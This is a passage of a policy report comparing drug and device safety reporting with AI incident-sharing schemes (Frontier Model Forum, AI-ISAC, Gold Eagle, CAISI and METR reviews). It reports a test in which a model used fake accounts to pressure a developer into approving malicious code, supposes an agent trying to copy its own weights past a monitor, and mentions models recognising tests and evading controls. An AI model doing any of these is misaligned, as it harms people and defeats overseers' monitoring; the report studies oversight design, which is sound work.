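Most unusual patterns turn out not to need action. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. About two thirds came from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from scientific literature. The staff closed 894, continued to monitor 99 and were still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. They sent only 33, or 2.7 per cent, to the EU's drug safety committee. National regulators sent it another 27. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to new information on the medicine's label, covering reactions that ranged from eyelash growth to circulatory shock. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a full review of the vaccine.

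Regulators found nearly all of these signals themselves. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies notified EU regulators of 61 signals as separate warnings. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one. The EU has since dropped the requirement to send such notifications. The low yield shows the value of giving a regulator individual cases as well as the company's conclusions. It doesn't prove that companies ignored problems, because a pilot programme had limited their monitoring of EudraVigilance to selected substances, and they could also raise concerns in their periodic reports.

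### Most reactions go unreported

A company can report only the adverse drug reactions that it finds or is told about. The best-known estimate of how many reactions go unreported comes from Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions researchers had detected, for example in hospital patients, with those that had been reported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises the results. Across 43 estimates, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 per cent.

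If the 94 per cent under-reporting rate applied to the arthritis drug, its 20 reports of liver failure would represent about 330 cases. A rate of 82 per cent would give about 110 cases, and 98 per cent would give 1,000. This range is too wide to justify using a general under-reporting rate to convert reports into cases for one drug.

In other studies, the reporting rate varied widely with the setting. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Canada's monitoring programme had received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 cases over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. In a study of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, 47.5 per cent of cases had been reported. A centre whose doctors study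 drug reactions may be unusually good at reporting them, so the Australian result probably doesn't show a general improvement.

*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number found per 10,000 doses used in a study that actively looked for reactions. Unlike the PRR, this method corrects for how widely patients use a drug. The researchers work for a drug company, whose sales figures and access to patients make such a comparison easier.

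Most of this information is missing because doctors and patients did not report reactions, which they seldom have a commercial reason to hide. Legal protection for companies would therefore recover little of it. An AI lab's staff see the results of its own tests directly, but the lab would have a similar problem learning about harm among its users.

Companies can also mislead regulators in the reports they do send. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported.

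### GSK and the Avandia studies

Between 2001 and 2007, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) left certain safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia out of the reports it had to send to the FDA, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The missing data came from studies conducted after the drug's approval, including two that GSK carried out because European regulators were worried about Avandia's effects on the heart. Starting in 2007, the FDA added two warnings of its most prominent type to the label, one for heart failure and one for heart attacks.

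GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report the data, and a federal court sentenced the company in July 2012 (Justice Department, *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars*, 2012). The fine for this offence was $242.6 million. GSK paid another $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misrepresented Avandia's safety to doctors, though these claims remained allegations. The rest of the $3 billion settlement mainly concerned the illegal promotion of other drugs and false price reports. GSK also signed a five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general that let the company take back bonuses from executives if they or their subordinates committed significant misconduct.

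The case shows that the duty can be enforced, but the punishment came five years after the offence ended and 11 years after it began. A manager deciding in 2001 whether to include an awkward result may have seen a fine as a remote prospect. The settlement also doesn't establish that the FDA would have acted sooner with the missing data.

GSK withheld the results of its own research, which outsiders were unlikely to see. The chance of a penalty for silence, q in the decision rule, was therefore low despite the legal duty to report. The whistleblower lawsuits in the settlement were about promoting drugs for unapproved uses, so they aren't evidence that an insider would have exposed the missing Avandia data.

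### Roche's 80,000 unprocessed reports

In 2012 UK inspectors carried out a routine inspection of safety reporting at the Swiss company Roche, as part of a European programme. During the inspection, Roche identified some 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed to see whether the company should send them to EU regulators. The reports included 15,161 deaths, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* (2012).

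The reports came from a programme that helped US patients with insurance and drug costs. It recorded every participant's death, whatever the cause, partly because it then had to stop shipping medicine and settle insurance payments. Many of these patients may have died of the diseases they were being treated for. EMA said at the time that it had no evidence that the reporting failure had harmed patients, and that doctors might already have reported some of the cases separately. The inspectors also found problems with the handling of about 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 cases from clinical trials.

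EMA opened a formal inquiry into Roche in October 2012, covering 19 medicines, according to EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche*. EMA investigates such cases and the European Commission decides on any fine, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. EMA submitted its final report in July 2016. In December 2017, the Commission announced in *Pharma investigations* (2017) that the case had closed without a penalty. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reported that this was the first case under the EU's penalty rules and that the Commission considered a fine unnecessary because Roche had already corrected the problems.

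If a company can avoid a fine by fixing its system after inspectors arrive, it has less reason to fix it earlier. But Roche told the inspectors about the 80,000 reports, and a large fine might have led other companies to tell inspectors less. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme handles this trade-off better because it rewards only early disclosure.

Staff in a commercial programme had collected the reports for another purpose, and Roche had not connected that programme to its safety department. Nothing in EMA's account suggests that the company deliberately hid the reports. The same could happen at an AI lab if customer support or sales staff received complaints that the safety team never saw. A promise of immunity would not help then. The US rule addresses this problem by requiring companies to review information "from any source" and to have written procedures for doing so. Inspectors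 can check whether the procedures work.

### Device reports that the public could not see

Manufacturers of medical devices also have to report injuries and malfunctions. Most of these reports went into MAUDE, a public FDA database that doctors and engineers searched for dangerous products. From 1997, however, the FDA let some companies send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and it kept the summaries in an internal database. Shuren, who headed the FDA's device centre, says in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency granted 108 of these exemptions. He argued that the programme had freed reviewers to concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

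A former FDA official said in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that about 15 people had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. But the programme became so obscure that Robert Califf, who led the FDA in 2016, said he had never heard of it. At least 1.1 million incidents entered the internal database between 2016 and the article's publication.

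Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, are an example. After one locked during an appendectomy, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A reporting ratio calculated from the public data would have made staplers look far safer than one calculated from the full data.

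The exemptions also gave some companies a commercial advantage. A consultant to device makers told KFF Health News that sales staff could show doctors only the public reports, which made a product with an exemption look better than its rivals.

In 2017 the FDA revoked many exemptions and required companies that kept theirs to publish the number of events in each summary. Even so, the agency accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released 5.7 million of the reports. A newer programme still allows summaries of some malfunctions, but these are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries.

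The companies had sent these reports to the FDA, yet the agency began its review of stapler safety only after the KFF Health News investigation. In 2021 it tightened its oversight of the devices. The timing suggests that secrecy had removed some of the pressure to act. An AI safety institute could not publish a report that explained how to make a pathogen with a model, but it could publish how many reports it had received, of what general type, and what it had done about them.

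### Private patients, named manufacturers

Drug safety reporting protects the identities of the people involved, but not the company's. US manufacturers identify each patient by a code instead of a name and address. They give the FDA the name of the person who reported the reaction so that the agency can ask questions. The FDA may not release the names of patients, health professionals or hospitals to the public. In the EU, an audit by the data protection authority led EMA to publish new instructions on which personal details companies must mask.

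The manufacturer's name, by contrast, appears on every report, along with the drug's name and, where known, the batch number. ASRS can delete an airline's name because a confusing chart is equally dangerous to every airline. Because side effects are specific to a drug, regulators have to combine all the reports about it, question the company that makes it, and change its label or remove a bad batch from sale. Removing only the company's name would achieve little, since many drugs have a single manufacturer and could be traced to it by the drug's name.

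Being named in a report harms a drug company less than it might seem, because its competitors have the same duty to report and appear in the same databases. One more report among millions attracts little attention. This removes much of the disadvantage that Avin and colleagues feared for an AI developer that discloses its incidents while its rivals do not. A report about a dangerous AI capability would also identify the lab, because the recipient would need to know which model it concerned.

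## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and the proposed AI-ISAC

Unlike a drug company that reports a side effect, an AI lab that warns its rivals about a problem with its own model can't assume they will have to do the same. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement meant to make these warnings easier, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since taken part in a pilot. xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them.

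Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum had tried out information-sharing on findings that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the Forum helped notify researchers at other labs. The 2025 agreement also covers information that a lab has not made public. It is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as enabling members to share.

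### What members may share, and what they may do with it

Shared information must belong to one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, acting without human control, or helping someone make a biological weapon.

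A member that receives information may use it for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum lists in its brief of May 2026.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Get better at detecting attacks and profiling attackers |
| Safe development of models | Close known safety gaps in training, for example with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for specific threats |
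| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and support independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that notice misuse, break-ins or odd behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix flaws in its own systems |

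This rules out every use that isn't on the list, so it is stricter than CI-ISAC's ban on using shared information for competitive advantage, but it would be just as hard to enforce. Suppose a lab explains that a new training method made its model much better at hacking. Its rivals would be allowed to use this only for safety, but the method might also help them build a better coding assistant, and their engineers can't forget it. The lab would probably not share the method, although the others need it to judge whether their own models are developing the same ability.

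The nine purposes do not include warning a government. A member that learned of a dangerous capability from a rival would therefore seem to need the rival's consent before telling CAISI, unless a law required it to report.

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how. The narrow scope probably helps with antitrust, because people comparing jailbreaks have little reason to discuss prices or release dates. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act would cover most of the threats and some of the vulnerabilities, but probably few of the capabilities of concern, so the labs have to rely on their own precautions for those capabilities. Like FS-ISAC's rules, the agreement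 can't stop a court from ordering a lab to hand over what it told the others.

### The first year's results

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and this has helped them make their models safer and more secure. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose.

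Outsiders can't check any of this. The Forum doesn't publish a count of what members shared, say which of them contributed, or identify any model that a lab changed as a result. CISA's figures for AIS at least showed how heavily that service depended on one participant, but nobody outside the Forum can tell whether all six companies contribute or one supplies most of the information.

It is also unclear how much members share about capabilities of concern. All the Forum's examples could come from categories that are easier to share. Telling rivals that its own model can help with a pathogen is harder for a lab than sharing a jailbreak that may work on their models too. Labs may have shared such findings and judged the details too sensitive to mention publicly, but publishing a yearly count for each category would reveal very little to an attacker.

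Under the Frontier Model Forum agreement, member labs share information with each other, and no government body takes part. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring "appropriate" sharing with governments, and it planned to bring in other AI companies first.

### Testing the Forum's argument on a near miss

The Forum argues that companies will tell each other less if reporting duties are broad or if sharing can itself trigger a duty to report. It cites no case of this happening, so the argument depends on its reasoning, which can be tested with a hypothetical near miss.

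Suppose an AI agent under test tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, and a monitoring tool blocks it. The lab tells the other five companies so that they can check their own tools. If the law required labs to report any such attempt they learned of, by anyone's model, those five competitors would have to report the first lab to the authorities. The first lab would very likely have kept quiet under such a law, so the Forum is right about this kind of law.

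If the law instead made each lab report attempts by its own models, a lab would owe the report before it told anyone, so telling the other labs would add no new duty. If the lab had failed to report, telling them would create five witnesses and so raise q, the chance of a penalty for silence. This could discourage sharing, but only by labs that were breaking the law.

The Forum's argument is more convincing when the law is vague. Under a duty to report any "serious loss of control", a lab's lawyers might decide that a blocked attempt doesn't qualify, while its engineers write to their counterparts that the attempt alarmed them. A regulator could later use that message to argue that the lab knew the event was serious, so the lawyers might tell the engineers to write less. The problem is the duty's vagueness more than its breadth. A clear duty to report every blocked attempt would remove the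 doubt as well as a clear exemption would, although it could produce more reports than a small office could read. Restricting how regulators can use the engineers' messages would also help.

An exemption for anything discussed in the forum would go too far, because a lab could then avoid a duty to report something by raising it there first. If one of the other five labs checks its records and finds that its own agent had succeeded in copying the weights, it should have to report this, even though it would never have looked without the warning. The best rule would leave each lab's duty to report as it would have been without the discussion.

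Under the narrow duties the Forum prefers, the original near miss would reach five competitors, and a government would learn about it only if the lab chose to report it.

### The AI-ISAC proposal

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to work with CAISI and the White House's cyber director to set up an AI-ISAC, which would help critical infrastructure sectors share intelligence about threats to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the only ISAC devoted to a technology rather than a sector. The publication expected AI companies to use it to exchange information and brief the government. Agencies could then warn businesses about dangers such as AI-written phishing emails, autonomous malware, and vulnerabilities in AI models.

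IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing information-sharing centre, considers an AI-ISAC unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing. IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, and ISACs in different sectors exchange warnings through a national council. The government can already send these ISACs any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks.

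The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention. Its case is still strong for attacks that use AI, because a hospital needs to know how to stop a malicious program and may not care whether a person or a model wrote it. The case is weaker for flaws in the models themselves, which the IT-ISAC barely addresses. A jailbreak that works on several labs' models is a problem for those labs first, and few of the people who can fix it work in hospitals or banks.

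In February 2026, the plan for the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the memo was still going through the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were considering several options, looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership, and trying to avoid duplicating private efforts. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reports that Andersen particularly wanted to avoid a government body running in parallel with industry's own. This was a real possibility, since the Forum's agreement was already almost a year old.

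Cybersecurity Dive reports that at the same event Andersen described an effort to replace staff CISA had lost. He didn't link the staff shortage to the delay, but it may be part of the explanation. By mid-2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of that task force.

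Legal protection is another difficulty. In 2025 DHS disbanded a council in which companies could discuss security with officials and each other, with some protection from liability. Its replacement lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Labs would probably ask for similar protection before speaking freely in an AI-ISAC.

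No agency appears to have announced the centre's launch since February. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August and could not verify progress on 33 of them from public information. Its text doesn't mention the AI-ISAC. In the same month, Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) described a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. That would give an AI-ISAC its own sector, as most other ISACs have.

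### Gold Eagle

A different body got started much faster. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, and on 14 July the White House (2026) announced it under the name Gold Eagle. AI models had become so good at finding software flaws that officials feared attackers would use them against banks, hospitals and power companies. The clearinghouse was supposed to help defenders find and fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them, without duplicating each other's scans.

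The announcement left much unsettled. The White House's cyber director said that developers of open-source models were involved but did not name any, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in its commentary *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), asks how long findings would stay among the participants and whether software companies would have to promise to fix what the scans found.

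If a lab's model finds a serious flaw in software that many hospitals use, for example, the lab can submit it to Gold Eagle, which checks it and removes duplicates. If the flaw meets the usual standards for disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, an older platform where the software's maker and outside coordinators work on a fix. VINCE belongs to CERT, the centre that lost a security company's trust in 2003 over its handling of confidential findings. People can sometimes report to VINCE anonymously.

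In August CISA described Gold Eagle as a tool for sorting reports before they reach VINCE. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) calls this a substantial reduction from the July plan. It notes doubts about whether CERT can handle so many reports, and fears that hackers will target a platform holding so many unfixed flaws. According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), CISA says the tool will supplement private efforts, not replace them.

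The 2015 Act protects information about software flaws, but a lab can't be certain that the protection applies here. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) questions whether a report that passes through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government, and whether the lab must use the official DHS channel instead. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that contracts with participants could fill gaps in the Act's protection.

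### Warnings about models or about attacks?

The table compares the information that each of the three channels would probably carry. The AI-ISAC column is the least certain because the government has not published a design for the AI-ISAC.

| Early risk signal | Forum agreement | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to steal a model | Yes | Probably | No |
| Way of defeating a model's safeguards | Yes | Possibly | Probably not |
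| Flaw that a model found in other software | Only the model's ability to find it | Possibly | Yes |
| Test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Does the government receive it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, limits the clearinghouse to software vulnerabilities and their patches. If one lab suddenly reported hundreds of serious flaws, officials could still guess that it had a model with unusual hacking ability. They could not make that guess if the lab kept its findings to itself.

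A lab with a worrying biological test result can therefore tell its competitors through the Forum, but neither government body seems designed to receive it. A third federal scheme might come closer to filling that gap. A national security memorandum of June 2026 called for leading AI companies and national security agencies to form a partnership by October, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. They would share threat intelligence and jointly attack models to find weaknesses. Through these tests, officials could learn what a model can do without waiting for the lab to volunteer a result. But the memorandum relies on companies being willing to take part, and some may be more cautious because it gives the work to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency.

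## Voluntary agreements between labs and government institutes

If a lab lets officials test a model before release, they can learn about a dangerous capability without waiting for the lab to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in August 2024, when they made research and testing agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

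### What the US agreements provide

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes an arrangement in which labs give CAISI their models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Reducing the safeguards helps because testers can't measure a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. CAISI evaluates the models, continues some of this work after release, and gives labs findings they can use to improve their products if they choose. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

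The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials could presumably compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or hacking that a lab isn't allowed to hold. A lab would find this testing hard to get elsewhere, so it counts towards the benefit a firm gets from sharing (B in the decision rule).

Other agencies also see the results. Their evaluators may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies. CAISI needs their help because an office of its size can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon. But a lab that signs an agreement with CAISI is also showing its model to agencies with other responsibilities.

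NIST's announcement does not cover confidentiality, who decides whether to publish a result, or any duty to report incidents. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* does not describe the changes. The signed documents may well cover confidentiality at length, but FS-ISAC and the FAA publish their rules, so a bank or a pilot can read them before deciding whether to report.

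The most important unknown for early risk signals is what a lab must report between tests. Suppose CAISI evaluates a model in March and finds its hacking ability unremarkable. In May the lab's staff discover that the model hacks far better when several copies work together. Unless the agreement requires the lab to report this, the government will keep relying on the March result.

### UK AISI's access

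UK AISI also depends on labs' cooperation. The British government published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. The institute still has enough access to produce findings that a lab would not welcome.

In one UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI, which published its own report of the incident, and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, which would mean the models are safer, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test, which would make the tests less informative. Boeing's regulator, by contrast, could not make its own assessment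 of the 2012 simulator test because Boeing never gave it the result.

### The flaws found in 2025

The best-documented exchange under these arrangements became public in September 2025. NIST's short notice *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI, in partnership with UK AISI, had identified security problems in both companies' systems. The details are in blog posts by the companies.

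In its post, OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI reported them privately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its safeguards to attack and changed the safeguards' design after one of the findings.

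In each case the government institute warned the lab, the reverse of the incident reporting described in earlier sections. The lab gave the institute access, the institute found the flaw, and the public heard about it only after the lab had fixed it. Nobody at OpenAI had to decide whether the flaw was serious enough to report, or write a document admitting that the company had known about it for months.

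These findings were also unusually easy to share. Engineers can fix a security flaw, and announcing the fix makes a company look responsible. Removing a model's knowledge of biology is much harder, and announcing that the model has it may delay a launch. The companies also chose what to describe, so their posts may have left out exchanges that ended in an argument or an unrepaired flaw. The episode shows that labs will accept bad news from a government tester and act on it quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they would volunteer their own.

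### The June 2026 order and the export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The federal government had promised not to interfere with the AI industry, but it then began to intervene in the release of individual models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order asking labs to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release |
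| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 31 July | Date on the government's finished framework for testing models |
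| 30 October | The White House cyber office refuses to release the framework |

The June order describes the testing as voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. The testing plan and Gold Eagle both came from that order and from fear of hacking, which Al Habtoor Research Centre describes as automated campaigns against thousands of systems at once. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) also attributes the withdrawal of Fable to security fears.

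Brennan Center (2026) describes the Commerce Department's action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A company that can't check every user's nationality has little choice but to withdraw the product from everyone, which is probably why Americans lost access too.

When Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the voluntary programme was really compulsory preapproval, and it considered the June events proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument from the left. Its main objection is that one president decides in near-total secrecy which models may reach the public, and it warns that he could favour allies or punish enemies. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might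 have done something similar.

Other objections are legal and economic. An analysis on Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the government could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

Some critics want the government to have stronger powers. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the basic parts of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action arbitrary and after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A lab can plan more easily for a strict rule it knows in advance than for a mild one that officials make up case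 by case.

### A framework the public can't read

The government has not let outsiders read the rule. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

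Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any of them. The government cited three Freedom of Information Act exemptions for the seven-page framework itself. They cover classified national security information, information protected by another law, and internal deliberations.

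Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the hacking skills that worry officials most could help an attacker. It's harder to see why the public can't know which companies are taking part or what the programme's legal basis is. Aviation reporting schemes publish their rules but keep the reporting pilot's name secret. A lab wants its disclosures to be confidential, but it also wants to know in advance what the government may do with them.

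Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which could lose access to American models under a rule it has never seen. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

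Labs also don't know what they would gain from taking part. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether a voluntary system can work while the trade-offs remain unclear.

### Did disclosure lead to restriction?

The evidence differs for the three government actions. The link is fairly clear for the June order, which the Center for American Progress traces to Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos. But that announcement was public, so the case provides little evidence about confidential reports.

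There seems to be no public evidence that the Commerce Department used anything Anthropic had told CAISI in confidence when it decided on the export controls of 12 June. Officials could have relied on the April announcement, their own tests, or what they saw after Fable's release. They may also have had other motives. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) takes the later limits on GPT-5.6 to show that the government had not singled Anthropic out. Those limits make a general policy more likely, but they don't rule out a grudge as well.

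The closest link between a private disclosure and a restriction comes from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and that it was starting with a limited release at the government's request. It also wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The government might have made the same request without the preview, since it would have heard about a major new model anyway. But a lab's lawyer reading the statement will notice that the company disclosed first and then lost about 12 days of open sales.

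Another reason for the lawyer to worry is that CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to the same secretary. The E-ISAC is similarly housed inside NERC, but CAISI has announced nothing like NERC's barriers between E-ISAC staff and enforcement staff. NASA has no enforcement power and is separate from the aviation regulator. CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which moves CAISI further from NASA's model.

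The decision rule can include this risk. In the first section's example, with a use restriction in place, the firm shared because the benefits of 4 exceeded the costs of 3. Suppose having a model off the market for a few weeks would cost the firm 100. If reporting raises the chance of this by 1 percentage point, the costs rise by 0.01 × 100 = 1 to 4, and the firm is indifferent. At 2 percentage points the costs are 5, and the firm does not report. A promise not to use the report in enforcement would help only if it also covered export controls and informal requests to delay a launch.

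However, only the extra risk that reporting creates for the lab matters. If CAISI is going to test the model anyway and would probably find the capability, the lab gains little by staying silent, and officials may treat it more harshly if they discover that it hid something. Pre-release testing can therefore encourage honesty even when the tester's government is powerful. This works best for capabilities that a test can find in 30 days. Officials who receive only the finished model may never see any trace of a near miss inside the lab, such as an agent that tried to get round its controls during training, so testing does little to encourage labs to report those.

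A warning should sometimes lead to a restriction. If a lab reports that its model can help a novice attack hospitals, delaying the release may be the right response. A lab can more easily accept the risk that its report will lead to a restriction if it knows who will decide, by what standard, how long the restriction can last, and how to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set such limits, including mandatory disclosure and review by judges.

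### What METR saw in confidence

Recipients outside government can also show the value of confidential access. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has no power to restrict a lab. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment looked at the danger from AI agents that these companies use internally.

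In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and gave METR the internal version. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

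Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version contributed to that criticism. They led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers still judged the risk to be low, but that verdict now rested more on the models' limited abilities than on the monitoring. It therefore needs checking again whenever a more capable model arrives, whereas good monitoring might have offered some protection against the next model too.

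Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. That is to its credit, though the arrangement would have allowed it to suppress a less favourable result. The review was also fairly light because METR relied only on the internal report.

METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, of the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic's public report had stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The private figures were closer to 2 than readers of the public report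 might have assumed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. This difference is substantial for an early risk signal because such a threshold is meant to alert people before the risk becomes high.

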